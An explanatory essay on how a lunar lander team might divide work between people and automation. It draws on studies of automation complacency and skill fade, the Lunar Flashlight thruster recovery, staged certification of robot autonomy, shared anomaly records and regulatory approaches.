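A team that distrusts its software can add human approvals, but these approvals help only if people notice mistakes. Suppose the lander's unloading robot asks for approval 60 times a day and one request in 5,000 is wrong. If an operator spends five minutes on each request, checking takes five hours a day. A wrong request appears only about once every 83 days, so an operator who approves every request without checking will nearly always be right.

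The space station has had a milder version of this problem. The onboard computer for its robotic arms must frequently stop for an "authority to proceed" command. According to Dickinson and colleagues, this safeguard has created a risk of complacency. The software's layers of scripts also make it hard for operators to tell when and how to step in.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 people without pilot training do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. Automation watched the engine gauges but missed some faults. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. In a follow-up where people had only the gauges to watch, they did well under both conditions. For the lander, this suggests that giving the supervisor less other work may protect the mission better than adding another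 approval.

Giving the software less to do doesn't always keep people better informed. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2002 with a simulated spacecraft air system. In one condition, software guided people through finding a fault. In another, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. In a third, it also carried out the repair unless they objected. When the software failed completely, as it did in a tenth of the trials, people used to receiving recommendations took longer to identify faults than people used to automatic repairs. Those with automatic repairs had used the time they saved to study the system's data.

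Skills can also fade unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the usual displays or recognising a failed instrument. A lunar controller who practises only steering might be able to steer the lander but not know when to take over.

None of these experiments involved professional controllers on a real space mission, so their percentages can't be carried over to the lander. Its team could measure its own operators' error rate by occasionally inserting a wrong request that the system would block even if approved, and counting how often operators approve it. If they approve most of these requests, human approval isn't working as a check.

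### How space professionals choose

Evidence on how professionals make these choices is thin. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, gives fuller results from five interviews that Smith and colleagues first reported in March 2024, so the two papers count as one study. The interviewees came from five different aerospace companies and had about 5 to 25 years of experience. Most were engineers who had become managers or executives. Each was interviewed for 30 to 60 minutes in November 2023. One researcher labelled the recurring ideas in the transcripts and sorted them into three themes.

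The interviewees considered signal delay, data links and the limited power of space computers. Cost and feelings also influenced their choices. One had given astronauts tasks that the system didn't need them for, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Another said that people in the industry want to be able to take back control even when doing so doesn't improve safety.

The interviewees disagreed most clearly about money. One said of autonomy that "you're spending $100 to save a nickel" and wanted very expensive missions to have only the autonomy they strictly needed. Another, who worked on satellite servicing, expected early investment in autonomy to pay off well and saw keeping trained staff who are rarely needed as a large expense. Both could be right about their own projects, since software costs less per craft when a company can use it on many similar ones.

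Few of the interviewees had operated a spacecraft, and they described different projects, so the study can't separate differences in judgement from differences between missions. A more direct test would be to give several teams the same lander, data and budget, have them assign the levels independently, and compare the results.

In *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues asked specialists from US space agencies how people and machines should share work on systems imagined for 2035. All of them expected more automation in an emergency than when a system first entered service. Starting with less automation is a sensible way to build trust, but the lander could have an emergency on its first trip, when the team trusts the software least and may have no time to act without it.

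### Moving work from the ground to Lunar Flashlight

The people operating Lunar Flashlight, a NASA probe about the size of a briefcase, had to do work that software might have done better. Soon after its launch in December 2022, debris began to clog its fuel lines, and its four thrusters became unpredictable. The student team that operated it from Georgia Tech had to use one thruster at a time.

Each thruster was off-centre, so firing it also twisted the probe. The reaction wheels could absorb this twist for only a few seconds at full thrust. Engineers therefore made the probe rotate once a minute, so that the twist from a correctly timed burn cancelled out over each turn. If the thrust changed during a burn, the twist no longer cancelled out, and people had to intervene. Software on the ground calculated and timed the commands, and operators approved them. The team used this method only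 twice before the thrusters stopped working.

Starr, Lightsey and Feigh (2025), in *Work Models that Compute*, simulated this manoeuvre with the work divided in two ways. In one version, people on the ground made the decisions, as in the real mission, and in the other the probe did everything. Both versions had the same scripted failure. After five minutes, the thrust dropped to a fifth of its earlier value, then to nothing, and partly recovered once the fuel pump had run in reverse.

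| | Ground control | Onboard control |
|---|---|---|
| One-way signal delay | 12 seconds | None |
| Time at normal thrust | 2 minutes | Over 6 minutes |
| Unwanted momentum at the end | About half removed | Removed |

Signal delay explains only part of the difference. Recovery requires checking the thrust, stopping the burn, deciding whether to reverse the pump, reversing it, estimating the new thrust and preparing another burn. The simulation allowed 91 seconds for these steps under ground control and 8 seconds on board, excluding signal delay. Starr and colleagues based the ground times on videos of the two real attempts, but the onboard times are for a hypothetical probe. It would have needed an accelerometer and more capable command software, and its thrust estimates were never wrong in the simulation.

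Other simplifications favoured ground control. The model left out the time operators spend confirming commands and didn't limit how much work they could handle at once. Starr and colleagues call the overall result unsurprising. Because the model included only one scripted failure, the result can't show how much better onboard control would be in general.

They also didn't test a mixed arrangement, in which the probe stops a bad burn by itself and people decide what to do next. The lander's team would probably want to consider this arrangement, and would also need to measure more than thrust, because Lunar Flashlight had nothing nearby to hit, while a wrong burn near the habitat could kill someone.

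### What staged certification can settle

Dickinson and colleagues propose that lunar robots earn autonomy in phases.

| Phase | Who operates the robot | What must happen before the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers test it on Earth | It performs well in physical tests and simulations |
| I | People control it from Earth while software watches, learns or advises | The real system performs as predicted |
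| II | Software controls it while people approve steps and can stop it | Software completes the agreed trials and matches or explains differences from human results |
| III | Software controls it while people check periodically | New surroundings or software lead to new trials |

The team first lists every task, from simple ones such as gripping a container to combined ones such as moving it with a rover. The mission's stakeholders then agree on how many trials each task needs, and require more where a failure could hurt astronauts or damage someone else's equipment.

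This would help with the lander's unloading robot. The company could compare the robot's performance under human and software control at the same site, and the rig's owner could see the evidence before the second trip. But people must choose an acceptable failure rate before they can use the method to decide when to move to the next phase. The method also assumes that full autonomy is the goal. A team that thinks a person should always approve switching on a cable near astronauts would have to stop at phase II and justify that some other way.

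The final descent doesn't fit the method, because people on Earth can't steer the lander through its last seconds in phase I or approve each correction in phase II. The team could run the landing software in shadow mode on other landers, or add runtime assurance to block some dangerous commands, but the first real landing would still start in phase III.

### Shared records and software requirements

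Jones and colleagues recommend that NASA, the Department of the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office (which operates American spy satellites) record and share anomalies, improve communication between developers and users of autonomous systems, and create a safe environment for testing them.

Shared anomaly records would help the lander most, because they address its shortage of evidence. If 20 companies pooled ten successful landings each, the highest failure rate they couldn't rule out would fall from 26% to 1.5%, provided the landers were similar enough to compare. Records of failures would be even more useful, because each one could become a new test. When 15 experts rated 11 gaps in the field, the lack of published anomaly data was the only one that most of them thought would take little new technology to close. Companies may still keep their failures secret from competitors,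 customers and insurers.

Better records can change a team's estimate of a risk, but they don't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should make a decision. Jones and colleagues found that standards for dividing roles between people and autonomous systems during design were inadequate or missing.

Under NASA's software engineering requirements, safety-critical software must respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazard, and no single software event may cause one. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software. If a short circuit in the lander's battery becomes dangerous in ten seconds, these requirements rule out waiting for instructions from Earth. If it takes two days, either people or software could respond in time, so the team still has to choose between them. The requirements apply to NASA's own projects, and to a private lander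 only if its contract includes them.

### Common rules or separate judgements

Europe's aviation regulator has a common rule based on consequences. According to Dickinson and colleagues, it initially accepts software trained on labelled examples only where failure couldn't destroy an aircraft or cause severe injuries. On the Moon, this rule would probably ban the lander's trained boulder detector from landings near astronauts. The astronauts could check compliance without understanding the software. But if the older, conventional detector missed more boulders, the rule would make the landing more dangerous for them.

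If each mission were judged separately, a company could compare the two detectors on the same terrain and choose the safer one. But the company may save money by choosing one over the other. A neighbour would also find it hard to predict what the lander will do if every company sets its own degree of oversight.

Common rules are therefore most useful for matters that outsiders depend on. They could set minimum landing distances, require a warning before a shared power supply is shut off, and list the changes that require a new review of an approval, such as a new neighbour, the arrival or departure of a crew, or retrained software. The division of work inside the lander depends too much on its battery, radio links and staff for one rule to suit every company. The team should decide that division case by case and write down its reasons so that the neighbour's engineers can challenge them.

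Even a simple rule about neighbours would need someone to apply it. If the rig's owner could veto any landing zone, it could keep a competitor away from the best ground by claiming that every landing was unsafe. Without a veto, the lander's owner could choose the wide zone and leave the rig's owner with most of the risk. An independent body would have to judge the objection using the same uncertain estimates of dust damage that divided the two teams.
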